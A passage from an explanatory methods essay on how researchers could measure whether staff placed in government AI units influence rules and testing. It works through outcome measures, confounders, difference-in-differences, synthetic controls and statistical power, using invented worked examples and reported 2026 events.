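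Comparing a proposal with the final rule misses anything that staff or lobbyists achieved before the proposal appeared. Yackee (2011), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, studied part of this earlier stage. Some US rules begin with an advance notice, in which the agency describes what it might do and asks for comments before writing a proposal. Yackee examined 19 such rules from seven transport-related agencies, which later withdrew seven of them. For each rule, coders recorded whether the agency had moved towards more or less regulation between the notice and the proposal or withdrawal.

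Yackee's team then telephoned people who had commented on the notices. Of the 126 who answered the question, 49 had also talked privately with officials. Commenters with private contact had an estimated 82 per cent chance of getting the kind of change they wanted, compared with 58 per cent for those without. The difference was larger for the withdrawn rules, at 41 percentage points, but Yackee treats that result as only suggestive because it comes from so few rules.

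The contacts may not have caused all of the difference. Officials might prefer to talk to people they already agree with, who would tend to get their way even without the contacts. The outcome measure is also crude, because a company that wanted to block a rule would count as successful if the agency made it slightly weaker.

Still, people with private contacts in the study were 62 per cent more likely than other commenters to suggest wording for the rule to officials. A network's phrases could therefore reach a first draft through an outside lobbyist as well as through a placement. A researcher would need dated internal drafts and records of meetings to tell these routes apart. Advance notices offer an earlier public text for comparison, but agencies seldom issue them. Yackee counted 647 rules that began with one between 1995 and 2006, when agencies completed 6,146 rules through the ordinary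 comment process.

### How long rules take

To measure speed, a researcher has to choose a starting date. The date of the proposal is easy to find, but staff may have worked on the rule for years by then, and some rules, like the 2022 export controls, have no proposal. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed* (2026) describes another shortcut, the direct final rule, which takes effect unless someone objects. Suppose a new official speeds up an agency by using these shortcuts for its simplest rules. A researcher who counted the days between proposal and final rule would leave out the fastest rules and might conclude that the agency had slowed down.

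Unfinished rules cause a similar problem. Suppose an agency makes six proposals, finishes four of them after 200, 300, 400 and 500 days, and is still working on the other two at day 600. The mean for the finished ones is

(200 + 300 + 400 + 500) ÷ 4 = 350 days.

This is too optimistic because it leaves out the two slowest. The mean for all six is unknown, since nobody knows when the last two will finish. But a median needs only the day by which half of the six had finished, which was day 400. (Averaging the third and fourth values, as people often do with an even number of cases, would give 450. Studies of waiting times usually take the first day on which half are complete.)

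The mean for finished proposals can fall even when an agency gets slower, so a study that counted only those proposals would make an official who blocked every difficult rule look fast. If the 500-day proposal had stalled as well, the mean for the finished proposals would fall to 300 days, while the median for all six would stay at 400. If the 400-day proposal had also stalled, the mean would fall to 250 days, and there would be no median yet because only two of the six would be finished.

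A withdrawn proposal is different from an unfinished one because it will never finish. Suppose the agency withdrew one of the two remaining proposals on day 250. The standard method for unfinished cases, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, would treat it as a proposal that researchers had merely lost sight of, with the same chance of finishing later as the rest. The estimated share still unfinished after day 500 would be

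5/6 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 ≈ 21%.

The fractions are the shares of remaining proposals that did not finish on days 200, 300, 400 and 500. The estimate implies that 79 per cent had finished, but the agency had finished only four out of six, or 67 per cent. Reporting the shares finished, withdrawn and pending separately is clearer. A network that favours light rules might have its greatest success in getting proposals withdrawn.

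Agencies can also stall a rule without withdrawing it. The US government's list of planned rules, the Unified Agenda, has a long-term category for rules that an agency does not expect to act on soon. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting — or is it?* counted 345 rules with annual economic effects of at least $100 million on the 2026 agenda, including 62 in the long-term category. A move into that category could be an early sign that an official has lowered a rule's priority.

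The number of rules on the agenda is much less informative. It was 243 in spring 2025, and the institute, a free-market advocacy group, attributes the increase to deregulation, because an agency usually also needs rulemaking to repeal a rule. Only five of the 345 were at the pre-proposal stage, so the agenda may also reveal little about the period when staff have the most freedom.

The choice of dockets also matters. Tran and colleagues included only dockets that had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance. That sample suits a study of the evidence officials received, but it could not show whether staff had caused other dockets to be abandoned.

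### Units that issue no rules

A placement at the UK institute or CAISI would first affect the unit's own work, such as the share of its tests that deal with each risk. But those shares can be misleading. If a unit runs 10 cyber tests out of 40 one year and 20 out of 100 the next, its cyber testing has doubled, but the share has fallen from 25 to 20 per cent. One test may also take an afternoon and another three months, so hours of staff time are a better measure. Even a rise in hours may not be due to the placement, because a serious cyberattack would probably lead any group of staff to do more cyber testing.

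How a unit divides staff and money between risks also shows its priorities, but a newcomer assigned to the loss-of-control team raises that team's share of staff before doing any work. The researcher should therefore leave the newcomer out of the count and check whether other staff or money later move to the team. Ministers or Congress usually set the total budget, so the most revealing part is what the unit's managers can move between teams themselves.

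Agreements with AI companies are another possible outcome to measure, and their terms matter more than their number. One company may provide a model a month before release with its safeguards switched off, while another provides the public version two days before. A researcher should record how long before release testers get access, what they can examine and who decides whether to publish the results. Easier terms for one company after its former employee joins the unit would be consistent with capture, while better access from every company would suggest that the new employee is competent.

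Companies and other governments also affect access. The UK institute lost 17 days of access at the White House's request, and a study that measured its staff's performance by days of access would count that loss against them.

Publications are the easiest output to count, but the count means little without the number of tests the unit ran. Publishing six reports from 60 tests suggests a more selective unit than publishing six from six. A unit may withhold a result because it would help attackers, or because the company or a minister objected. Researchers would also want to record how long the unit takes to publish after a test ends and whether the report names the company. If publication stops altogether, as it did at CAISI in 2026, outsiders lose much of the evidence they would need to measure other outcomes.

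For a unit that only advises, the outcome closest to a policy change is adoption of its work by other bodies. A regulator might write the unit's test into a rule, or a company might delay a release because of a result. Love distinguishes between citing and changing. The minister, Narayan, cited the institute's work when he told Parliament about its finding on cyber tasks. A new duty to report incidents would be a change if the finding had led to it. Adoption can take years, and if the adopting body also employs people from the same network, adoption may reflect the network's wider reach more than any one placement.

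### Choosing outcomes in advance

With so many possible outcomes, a researcher who tries them all will probably find an apparent effect somewhere. If a placement has no effect on 20 independent outcomes, and the researcher tests each at the usual 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The solution is to choose a few outcomes, and exactly how to measure them, before looking at the data. One should be an outcome that a general change in the department would affect but the placement plausibly could not. For example, the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, also regulates fisheries. If it starts finishing fishing rules faster in the same months that its AI work speeds up, the new AI specialist is probably not the reason the AI work sped up.

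| Outcome | What to record | What to decide in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Reach of a rule | Companies and models that the main duty covers | The date of the count |
| Changes to a draft | Obligations that would make a company act differently | Who reads them, without knowing who wrote them |
| Borrowed wording | Phrases shared with the network's earlier papers, minus those shared with comparable groups' papers | Which papers and groups to include |
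| Timing | Shares finished, withdrawn and pending after 400 days | When the clock starts |
| Testing priorities | Staff hours on each risk, excluding the person placed | How to classify the risks |
| Adoption | Outside bodies that changed a rule, test or release because of the unit's work | What counts as a change |
| Should not be affected | Days that the Commerce Department takes to finish fishing rules | Which fishing rules to include |

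## What else could explain a change in policy?

Suppose a unit hires someone from an advisory network that favours strict rules, and its rules then become stricter. The new hire may have caused the change. But some other factor, called a confounder, may have led the unit both to hire someone from that network and to tighten its rules. Somebody else in government may have made the change, or the new hire may have had no part in the rules that changed.

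### Leaders hire people who already agree with them

A minister who wants strict AI rules will look for advisers who want them too. The advisers then help write the rules the minister already wanted, and outsiders conclude that the ministry got its ideas from the advisers.

Political leaders tend to place different kinds of appointees in different agencies. Hollibaugh et al. (2014) studied 1,307 people whom Barack Obama appointed in his first six months as president. Those he chose to reward past support, rather than for their policy views, were more likely to go to agencies that were off his agenda or already shared his views. The people he chose for their policy views were therefore probably more common in agencies he wanted to change. A study comparing the two groups could then find more policy change under those chosen for their views, even if no appointee had made any difference.

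The evidence from central banks is more direct. *(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Kokas and colleagues, 2023) covers 316 appointments of governors in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. Of these governors, 45 per cent shared an ideology with the ruling party, and 27 per cent had come straight from a job in the executive branch. The researchers judged how political each appointment was from such ties, the governor's qualifications, the manner of the succession, press coverage and the opinions of academic economists.

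Over the same period, many countries passed laws to protect their central banks from politicians. Ioannidou and colleagues found that appointments nevertheless became more political, especially where the bank had gained more freedom over its operations. They suggest that politicians who lose one means of control make more use of another. Some of the evidence is subjective. It comes from a 2020 survey of economists about governors who took office as long ago as 1985, so the economists may have judged some appointments by what the governor did later.

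Political selection could help explain why governors from finance deregulate more. It also makes it harder to interpret Ioannidou and colleagues' finding that political appointments are associated with worse inflation. A loyal governor may have kept interest rates too low, or a government that wanted low rates may have pressured whoever held the post.

The US administration picked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director of CAISI in 2026, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. The White House then removed Burns when it realised that the new director had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk. The White House apparently objected to Burns's former employer, not to any opinion about policy. Still, if leaders remove people they distrust this quickly, the staff who remain will tend to suit them, and agreement between staff and policy is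 then weak evidence of who influenced whom.

A researcher can check this explanation by looking at what the leader said before the adviser's appointment. If a minister had already promised a 30-day notice period, the adviser who arrived later did not supply the idea. Similarly, if policy reverses under a new government while the same officials stay in their posts, the leaders probably matter more than the staff.

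### Agencies hire experts because a rule is coming

An agency that has to write a rule on AI by a certain date needs people who understand AI, and it may recruit them from the few organisations that have any. The rule then comes out after they join, even though it was already planned. The EU AI Office, for example, recruited people to enforce a law that legislators had already passed, so hiring them can't have caused the law to exist.

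Mark Hallerberg and Joachim Wehner have studied when democracies put trained economists in charge of economic policy. Their question matters here because the circumstances that lead to an appointment may also lead to the policy change. If a government turns to economists in a financial crisis, the crisis may account for much of the reform that follows.

Emery and Faccio examined the order of events on the company side. They counted the people in each company's top posts who had joined within two years of leaving a given agency. They then compared this number with the number of binding phrases in that agency's rules for the company's industry. In simplified form, the model is

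Former regulators(i, a, t) = α₁ × Rules(i, a, t − 1) + α₂ × Rules(i, a, t) + α₃ × Rules(i, a, t + 1) + fixed effects + error,

for company *i*, agency *a* and year *t*. Rules is the logarithm of the number of binding phrases plus one. A positive α₁ means that companies appoint former regulators after rules tighten, and a positive α₃ means that they do so beforehand.

Companies appointed between 10.3 and 28.9 per cent more former regulators in the year after the rules tightened by one standard deviation, a common yardstick for a sizeable change. The evidence that companies hired more of them before the rules tightened was much weaker, and the estimate of that effect, α₃, was not significant at the 5 per cent level in any version. So if a heavily regulated company has many former regulators at the top, the rules may well have come first. The increases were small in absolute terms, however,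 and even the largest estimate amounts to about six extra former regulators for every 10,000 pairings of a company with an agency that regulates it.

The estimate also depends on what the researchers hold constant. Among agencies that regulate the company, it was 28.9 per cent. When Emery and Faccio controlled for changes that affected a whole agency in a given year, it fell to 16.3 per cent and was significant only at the 10 per cent level. They attribute much of the original link to these changes, such as a general shift in regulation policy. A study of placements would face the same problem, because an agency that is becoming stricter overall may also be hiring more specialists.

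Emery and Faccio studied people leaving agencies, so their results apply to agencies' own hiring only by analogy. But an agency knows its plans before companies do, and can recruit staff to work on a rule months before the public hears of it. Those hires would then come before the published rule and appear to have caused it.

Dated documents can show whether an agency was already planning a rule before the newcomer applied. If a statutory deadline, budget request or job advertisement described the rule by then, the newcomer did not cause the agency to start work on it, but may still have changed its content or sped it up. An earlier recruit from the same network may have started the project, so it also helps to check who wrote the advertisement.

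### How a plan can look like an effect

In an invented example, half of 100 agencies plan a strict rule, which would score 70 on a strictness scale, and the other half plan a mild one, which would score 50. Agencies with strict plans want more specialists, so 80 per cent of them hire network staff, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Network staff make rules 2 points stricter. The agencies that hire them average 68 and the rest average 54, so comparing the two groups would put the effect at 14 points instead of 2.

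| Agency's plan | Network staff | Agencies | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Yes | 40 | 72 |
| Strict | No | 10 | 70 |
| Mild | Yes | 10 | 52 |
| Mild | No | 40 | 50 |

The average score for agencies with network staff is

(40 × 72 + 10 × 52) ÷ 50 = 68,

and for agencies without them it is

(10 × 70 + 40 × 50) ÷ 50 = 54.

The raw gap is 14 points, seven times the true effect of 2 points. The other 12 points arise because strict planners make up 80 per cent of the agencies with network staff and 20 per cent of those without. The difference between those shares is 60 per cent, and 60 per cent of the 20-point difference between the plans is 12 points. Comparing only agencies with the same plan gives the true effect, which is 72 − 70 = 2 for the strict planners and 52 − 50 = 2 for the mild ones.

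In practice, nobody outside the agency may know what it planned. Suppose the researcher guesses from press reports and mislabels 10 of the 50 strict planners as mild and 10 of the 50 mild planners as strict, with the same error rate whether or not the agency hired network staff. Comparing agencies with the same label then gives a gap of about 11 points. The labels are right for 80 per cent of agencies, but comparing agencies this way removes only about a quarter of the error in the gap.

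The comparison also has to use the plans agencies had before the hire. If network staff arrive early and persuade an agency to switch from a mild plan to a strict one, comparing agencies with the same final plan would leave out that switch, which is the staff's main achievement.

### New governments and striking AI releases

A change of government replaces senior staff and policy at the same time. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's AI order on the first day of his term, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). In a before-and-after comparison, any adviser who started work that week would appear to have had a large effect on policy.

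A powerful new model can also change policy. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. According to Lawfare, companies with early access warned that it could undermine the security of critical infrastructure, and administration officials then showed interest in tighter control of AI. After pushback from figures aligned with Silicon Valley, the White House settled on a voluntary scheme in early June, then changed course again less than two weeks later.

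The people making AI policy were changing as well. David Sacks had left his White House post earlier in the year, and his fellow adviser Sriram Krishnan was about to leave, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, was worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive to his concerns, though she had not usually dealt with AI policy from day to day. Looking only at the list of staff or only at the technology could lead someone to attribute the policy change to Sacks's departure alone or to Mythos alone.

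Both explanations could be partly right. The release of Mythos could have brought Wiles into AI policy, and Wiles could then have changed it. If so, it would be wrong to hold the post constant when measuring the effect of Mythos, or to ignore the release when measuring the effect of Wiles.

The Mythos release may explain less of the policy change than it appears to. By early May, officials were discussing a framework under which the Pentagon would test AI models before federal, state and local governments used them. One of Axios' two sources said this work had begun before the release. Many of the ideas under discussion had also appeared in the Biden order that Trump revoked, so they were available to anyone in government who wanted to revive them.

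The best check is to look at places that experienced the same event without the staff change. Every government learned about Mythos at roughly the same time. If several of them tightened their policies without changing staff, the release of Mythos is the more likely cause. The new recruit becomes a more plausible cause if only the recruit's office acted. When the event is a change of government, the comparison has to be within one country, between departments that brought in network staff and departments that did not.

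### One funder, several routes

A foundation that pays a fellow's salary may also fund the think tank that writes the policy proposals, the academics whose research supports them and the campaigners who lobby for them. If the fellow's office adopts one of the proposals, the fellow may have suggested it, but colleagues may equally have read the think tank's paper or met the campaigners.

The best evidence on such parallel routes comes from companies' charitable grants. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) matched comments on US federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with the tax filings of large companies' foundations. If a company's foundation had given a nonprofit money in the previous year, the nonprofit was 76 per cent more likely to comment on the same rule as the company. The comparison is within each pair of company and nonprofit, so the result does not simply reflect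 some pairs always caring about the same subjects.

Comments from recent grantees also resembled the donor's comments more closely than comments from other nonprofits did. The researchers checked that comments with similar wording did not express opposite opinions. When a recent grantee had commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the donor's comments, and the agency was more likely to cite the donor by name.

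A nonprofit's comments to an agency may resemble those of a company that funds it because the nonprofit changed its position for money, or because the company gave money to a nonprofit that already agreed with it just when the agency was about to write a relevant rule. Bertrand and colleagues find the second explanation less convincing, because the same company and nonprofit wrote more similar comments just after a grant than at other times. They accept that a company could still be timing its grants very precisely. Under either explanation, officials who do not know about the grant may treat the two comments as independent support for the same view.

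The study measures how the agency explains a rule, not what the rule requires. It also looks at companies and their foundations, and a funder of AI policy work may be more open about its grants than they are. Open Philanthropy, for example, named its fellows and their hosts. When officials know about a connection, they can take it into account.

A researcher could look for the funder's proposals in offices that received the same papers and briefings but had no fellow. If those offices adopted the proposals as often as offices with fellows did, the fellows probably added little. The dates of the grants would help too, since a proposal that an office adopted before its fellow arrived must have reached the office another way.

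The funder's other spending is a confounder in a study of one fellow, but it is part of the effect being measured in a study of the whole advisory network, which includes the funder and its think tanks.

### The next candidate might have done the same

Anna's runner-up would have written almost the same rule because the two came from the same network. In the example of the 100 agencies, suppose that each network recruit had a 90 per cent chance of being replaced by another member of the network if they had turned the job down. One recruit's expected effect is then

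(1 − 0.9) × 2 = 0.2 points.

Having network staff instead of other staff still has an effect of 2 points. Comparing agencies with the same plan also gives 2 points, because it compares network staff with outsiders, not with the people who would have replaced them. A newspaper could report the 2 points as the influence of a particular recruit and overstate that recruit's influence tenfold.

Two changes in Washington in 2026 show how much replacements can vary. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council had worked with Sacks and Krishnan on overriding state AI laws, and Axios reports that people in Washington saw Baasch as continuing their work. Either adviser's departure may therefore have changed less than their prominence suggests. At CAISI, by contrast, the post of director passed from an AI researcher to two people from government science within about three months. The administration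 replaced Burns, the researcher, with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. When Fall resigned in July, Arvind Raman, the head of CAISI's parent institute, took over as acting director, Mitchell reports.

The shortlist for a post is the most useful evidence of who would otherwise have filled it. Without one, a researcher can look at the previous and next holders of the post, but they may differ from the runner-up. For example, Burns's successor came from a different background partly because the White House had objected to Burns's. In an ordinary recruitment round, the runner-up might have been another researcher from an AI company.

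### Superiors and other offices change the text

Many people can revise a draft before it becomes policy, so the final text may not reflect what its first author wanted. The voluntary scheme of June 2026 lets AI companies give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes pushback from the tech industry and other parts of the White House against earlier ideas.

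If a placed official had written the draft's 90-day window, a study of the final order would miss most of that official's influence on the draft. Conversely, if a senior official had raised the window from 30 days to 90, a researcher who knew only who wrote the first draft might have credited the change to that person.

Superiors can also decide what a unit publishes. CAISI had publicly compared leading Chinese models with American ones, as the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office notes with approval. Then it stopped publishing. According to Gizmodo's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, several officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to stop. A researcher who knew only that the centre had lost one director in the spring and another in the summer might blame the turnover instead. If the officials would have given any director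 the same instruction, Burns would have faced it too.

The centre has since become harder to separate from the White House. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to a report in The Information relayed by Reuters in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November, ABC News published an Associated Press report in which two former officials said staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Either way, a change in the centre's work after these moves might come from the White House rather than from anyone who joined the centre.

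Dated drafts would show where a change came from, particularly if they record who made each edit. A researcher should compare the text that left the unit with the text that came back. This comparison still misses some of a superior's influence, because staff who expect their superior to reject a 90-day window may write 30 days from the start.

### Ethics rules can keep an official out

A newcomer may have had no part in the decision that critics blame on them. US conflict-of-interest law generally bars federal employees from working on matters that would affect their own financial interests, such as shares in an AI company. Under ethics rules, new officials are also generally expected to recuse themselves for a year from specific matters involving a recent employer if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality. The agency can let them take part.

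The second restriction applies only to specific matters, such as a testing agreement with one company, and so usually does not cover a rule for all AI developers. Someone who left Anthropic a few months earlier might therefore have to stay out of tests of Anthropic's models but could help write a standard that applied to Anthropic and its competitors.

When officials recuse themselves from some rules, their influence can look smaller than it is. Suppose an official makes every rule they work on 10 points stricter, but has to stay out of six of the agency's ten rules. Average strictness across all ten will rise by only 4 points. A researcher who knows which four rules the official worked on can recover the full 10-point effect.

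If an agency treats a company just as leniently when its former employee stands aside from a matter as when the employee takes part, the employee's own decisions are probably not the reason for the leniency. Colleagues might still go easy on the company out of friendship, so this doesn't rule out every kind of favouritism. Records of who stands aside are also patchy. The US Office of Government Ethics publishes the ethics agreements of nominees who need Senate confirmation, but outsiders will seldom find out when a junior tester has stood aside.

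### When a real effect is invisible

Confounders can also hide an effect or reverse its direction. Suppose the network in the example sends its staff where rules are weakest, so that they join 80 per cent of the agencies with mild plans and 20 per cent of those with strict plans. They still add 2 points at each agency they join. The average is now 56 for agencies with network staff and 66 for agencies without them, so the network would appear to weaken rules by 10 points even though it makes them stricter.

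An official may also affect policy without causing a visible change. If a new minister wants to cut a rule's score from 70 to 50 and a placed official talks the minister out of it, the score stays at 70. The official's effect is 20 points, but a before-and-after comparison gives zero. The comparison can also give zero when two officials from opposing networks cancel each other out, with one adding a duty and the other getting it removed.

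This matters most for networks that favour light rules, because success for them often means that a rule is never issued. CSIS concludes that worries about Mythos did very little to change the administration's overall approach. Officials who favour light rules may have stopped something stricter, or the president may never have been willing to sign it. The published order would be the same either way, so a researcher would need the abandoned drafts, the objections to them and evidence of what the president would have accepted without those objections.

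## Which research designs can isolate one person's effect?

To isolate one official's effect, a researcher needs to know what another official would have written in their place. The researcher could not learn this even from every abandoned draft. Research designs therefore estimate it from a comparison, such as the same unit at an earlier date or the same official in another job. Each design relies on an assumption that the data cannot fully check.

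Event studies like the one on judges can also line up appointments by start date. Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, used one to study Russian procurement officials, who buy standard goods for schools, hospitals and ministries. They found 65,000 occasions on which an organisation switched officials, and rated each official by the prices that official paid when buying for other organisations. When an organisation switched from an official in the worst quarter to one in the best, its prices fell by about 18 per cent. The drop came right at the switch, with no sign of an earlier decline, and prices rose by a similar amount after switches in the other direction.

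The key assumption is that nothing else affecting the outcome changes when the official is replaced. Coincidences tend to average out over 65,000 switches, but CAISI's changes of director in 2026 would provide only two, which is too few for that.

### Subtracting what happened elsewhere

Difference-in-differences deals with events that affect everyone by subtracting the change in units that made no appointment. If an agency's strictness score rises from 50 to 60 after a fellow arrives, and a similar agency without a fellow goes from 50 to 56, the estimated effect is 10 − 6 = 4 points. With many units and periods, researchers usually estimate

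Y(u, t) = unit effect(u) + period effect(t) + β × Placement(u, t) + error.

Placement equals 1 once unit *u* has its fellow, and β is the estimated effect of the placement. The unit and period effects work like the country and year effects in the central bank study.

Comparing changes at agencies with and without a placement works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without it, an assumption called parallel trends. Researchers usually check that the groups moved together beforehand. But that check would miss an agency that decides on a strict rule in March and hires a specialist in April to write it, because its record would look like the other agencies' until March.

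Other offices of the same government are the most natural comparison group for an AI unit, as long as they do not work closely enough with the new official to be influenced too.

### When placements start at different times

Fellows usually start in different years, which can badly bias the standard regression's estimate. In the invented example below, agency A gets a fellow in year 2 and agency B gets one in year 3. Without fellows, both would have stayed at 50. Each fellow adds 2 points in their first year, and A's fellow adds 8 in their second, having learned how the agency works.

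| Year | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50, no fellow | 50, no fellow |
| 2 | 52, fellow's first year | 50, no fellow |
| 3 | 58, fellow's second year | 52, fellow's first year |

The true effects are 2, 8 and 2 points, an average of 4. The regression's estimate is the average of two comparisons. From year 1 to year 2, A gains 2 points while B gains none, which gives +2. From year 2 to year 3, B gains 2 points while A, now the comparison, gains 6, which gives −4. The estimate is therefore −1, which would mean that fellows weaken rules, even though every fellow made them stricter.

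Econometricians call the second comparison "forbidden" because it compares a newly treated unit with one already treated, as *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) explains. Newer methods compare each unit only with units that have not yet had a placement. Here they would use only the first comparison and give +2, which is correct for a fellow's first year. They could not estimate the effect in the second year, because by then every agency has a fellow.

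Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to rerun 1,430 regressions from 116 economics papers to test how much this matters in practice. Switching to a newer method changed the sign of the estimate in 12.0 or 14.9 per cent of comparisons, depending on the method. Some of those changes were noise, and the two estimates had opposite signs and differed significantly in only 2.8 or 3.9 per cent of comparisons.

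The problem looks worse in business research. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, found that the sign of the estimate changed in 18.0 or 25.1 per cent of comparisons. These came from fewer than 30 papers, so one paper could shift the figures noticeably. With one of the two newer methods, the clearest predictor of a changed sign was that every unit eventually got the treatment. A study of AI placements should therefore include some offices that never take a fellow.

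### The same official in different posts

If an official moves between organisations, a researcher can see whether results follow the person or stay with the organisation. The usual model is

Y(i, o, t) = person effect(i) + organisation effect(o) + period effect(t) + error,

for person *i* in organisation *o* at time *t*. Only people who move, or organisations that change people, make it possible to separate the first two effects. The model allows good officials to join good organisations. But it assumes that people do not move because they suit one organisation especially well, or because its performance was already changing.

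Best and colleagues report that officials and organisations together explain 39 per cent of the variation in the prices Russia pays for the same goods, with about half of that due to individual officials. This figure appears to compare standard deviations, since the combined effects have a standard deviation of 0.49 and log prices have one of 1.28, a ratio of 38 per cent. Most studies instead report shares of variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. On that scale, the combined share is about 15 per cent, and the individual officials' share falls from 21 per cent to about 4 per cent.

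*Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector* (Fenizia, 2022) studied managers who rotated between Italian social security offices. It measured productivity as the number of claims processed per worker, weighted by how long each type of claim should take. Managers explained 9 per cent of the variance in productivity, but a manager one standard deviation better than average raised an office's productivity by 10 per cent, so a small share of variance can still mean a useful effect.

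The managers achieved this with little power over staffing, because hiring was frozen and they could rarely fire anyone. Most of the gain came from older workers retiring when a more productive manager took over. In the main offices, an anti-corruption law forced managers to move every five years, which made it harder for them to choose when they moved. Fenizia also found no loss of quality.

*The Role of Top Managers in the Public Sector* (Janke, Propper and Sadun, 2019) found much less influence among directors of English public hospitals between 2000 and 2014. Directors explained between 1 and 9 per cent of the variance, depending on the measure, while the hospitals themselves explained between 22 and 74 per cent. A director's results at one hospital also barely predicted their results at the next. The correlation was close to zero for finances and 0.14 for infection rates, the highest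 of the six measures.

| Study | Officials | Individuals' share of variance | Organisations' share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and colleagues | Russian procurement officials | About 4% | About 7% |
| Fenizia | Italian office managers | 9% | About 27% |
| Janke and colleagues | English hospital directors | 1–9% | 22–74% |

The hospital directors' pay at one hospital did correlate with their pay at the next (0.52). Hospital boards evidently thought some directors were worth more than others, although the results gave little support for this. An AI adviser's reputation in Washington may be an equally poor guide to the adviser's effect on policy.

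Janke and colleagues suggest that directors, who averaged 3.7 years at each hospital, may not have stayed long enough to change such complex organisations. Most fellows stay for less time. The study's method may also miss some influence, because it assigns the same hospital results to every director on a board and cannot separate the effects of two people who served on exactly the same dates.

Muñoz and Otero Ruiz-Tagle (2025), in *Managers and Public Hospital Performance*, found that competitive recruitment and better pay for chief executives of Chile's public hospitals reduced hospital deaths by 8 per cent, as executives who had studied management replaced doctors with no management training. The equivalent in AI policy would be a change in which network an agency recruits from.

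A rule's notice period has no obvious better direction, unlike prices or processed claims. A study of people who move between AI posts would also need an outcome that means the same thing in both posts, so it could not compare a tester's work at CAISI with that person's later work in the White House. Fellows who serve in two congressional offices are more promising, but the model assumes that fellows and offices do not choose each other for a good fit, and Horizon's fellows and host offices may well do so.

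### Cases assigned at random

If a unit assigns its cases at random, each official gets a similar mix, so any large difference in decisions should come from the officials. Researchers have used this idea to study judges and patent examiners. *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025) explains how to test whether the assignment was as good as random.

The EU AI Office could use a lottery to decide which qualified official leads each structured dialogue with a company. A researcher could then compare the commitments obtained by officials from a network with those obtained by their colleagues. Managers will want cyber specialists on cyber cases, so the office would have to hold a separate lottery for each specialism. It should also exclude cases where an official would have to stand aside, such as those involving a former employer.

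Researchers can also use the lottery to estimate the effects of strict decisions, such as whether requiring a company to fix a model reduces incidents, but this requires more assumptions. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, in *Leniency Designs*, list average monotonicity among them, which means roughly that the officials who would be strict on any given case tend to be the stricter officials overall. An official who is strict about cyberattacks but relaxed about biological risks could violate it. The main obstacle for an AI unit is the small number of cases, since few companies build leading models and each official would handle only a handful.

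### A comparison unit made from several others

No other country has an exact twin of the UK AI Security Institute, but a weighted average of other units might resemble it. This is the synthetic control method, which estimates the counterfactual as

w₁ × Y₁ + w₂ × Y₂ + …,

where each Y is another unit's outcome and the weights *w* make the average match the unit of interest before the appointment. Suppose an institute spends 25 per cent of its testing hours on cyberattacks, while two foreign institutes spend 20 and 40 per cent. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 reproduce the 25 per cent. A year after an appointment, the foreign institutes are at 24 and 44 per cent, so the synthetic institute is at 29. If the real one has reached 35, the estimated effect is 6 percentage points.

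The method assumes that a mixture of institutes that matched before the appointment would have kept matching if the appointment had not been made. In this example the match proves nothing, because a mixture of two institutes at 20 and 40 per cent can reproduce any single figure in between. A match that holds through years of rises and falls is more convincing, but the UK institute has existed only since November 2023.

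Abadie (2021) warns in *Using Synthetic Controls* that applying the method without regard to context and data can produce misleading estimates. For AI units, the context includes their influence on each other. For example, the British institute lost 17 days of access because of the White House request. If a new US official had been behind that request, the institute could not have served as an unaffected comparison.

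### Fellows and near-miss applicants

Fellowship programmes turn away people who are almost as good as those they accept. If a programme scores applicants out of 100 and accepts everyone with at least 80, those who scored 79 should be very similar to those who scored 80. Comparing the two groups requires assuming that selectors did not raise their favourites' scores to get them accepted.

Comparing narrowly accepted applicants with narrowly rejected ones would improve on the retention figures that Horizon publishes. If 95 per cent of the accepted group were working in policy three years later, but so were 80 per cent of the rejected group, the fellowship would have raised the share by 15 percentage points. The comparison should include everyone who got an offer, even if no office then took them, because host offices also choose whom they want. A class of 15 has too few people near the acceptance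 cutoff, so the researcher would have to combine several years of applications.

The near-miss comparison measures the fellowship's effect on careers. To measure its effect on policy, a researcher would do better to compare offices that got a fellow with offices that narrowly missed getting one.

### How large an effect could a study detect?

Statistical power is the chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Suppose a researcher has 40 independent documents, and an official from a network worked on 20 of them. With 80 per cent power and a test at the 5 per cent level, the smallest detectable effect is

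(1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.89 standard deviations.

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. If notice periods have a standard deviation of 10 days, the effect would have to be about nine days for the study to detect it with that power. The study would probably detect the 19-day difference between the strict and light networks in Anna's example. The researcher would need about 785 documents to detect Anna's own two-day effect with the same power.

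A study of 40 documents could still detect a true effect of two days by luck. But with so few documents, an estimate is significant only if it is at least 0.62 standard deviations, or about six days, so any significant estimate in the right direction would be at least three times the true effect.

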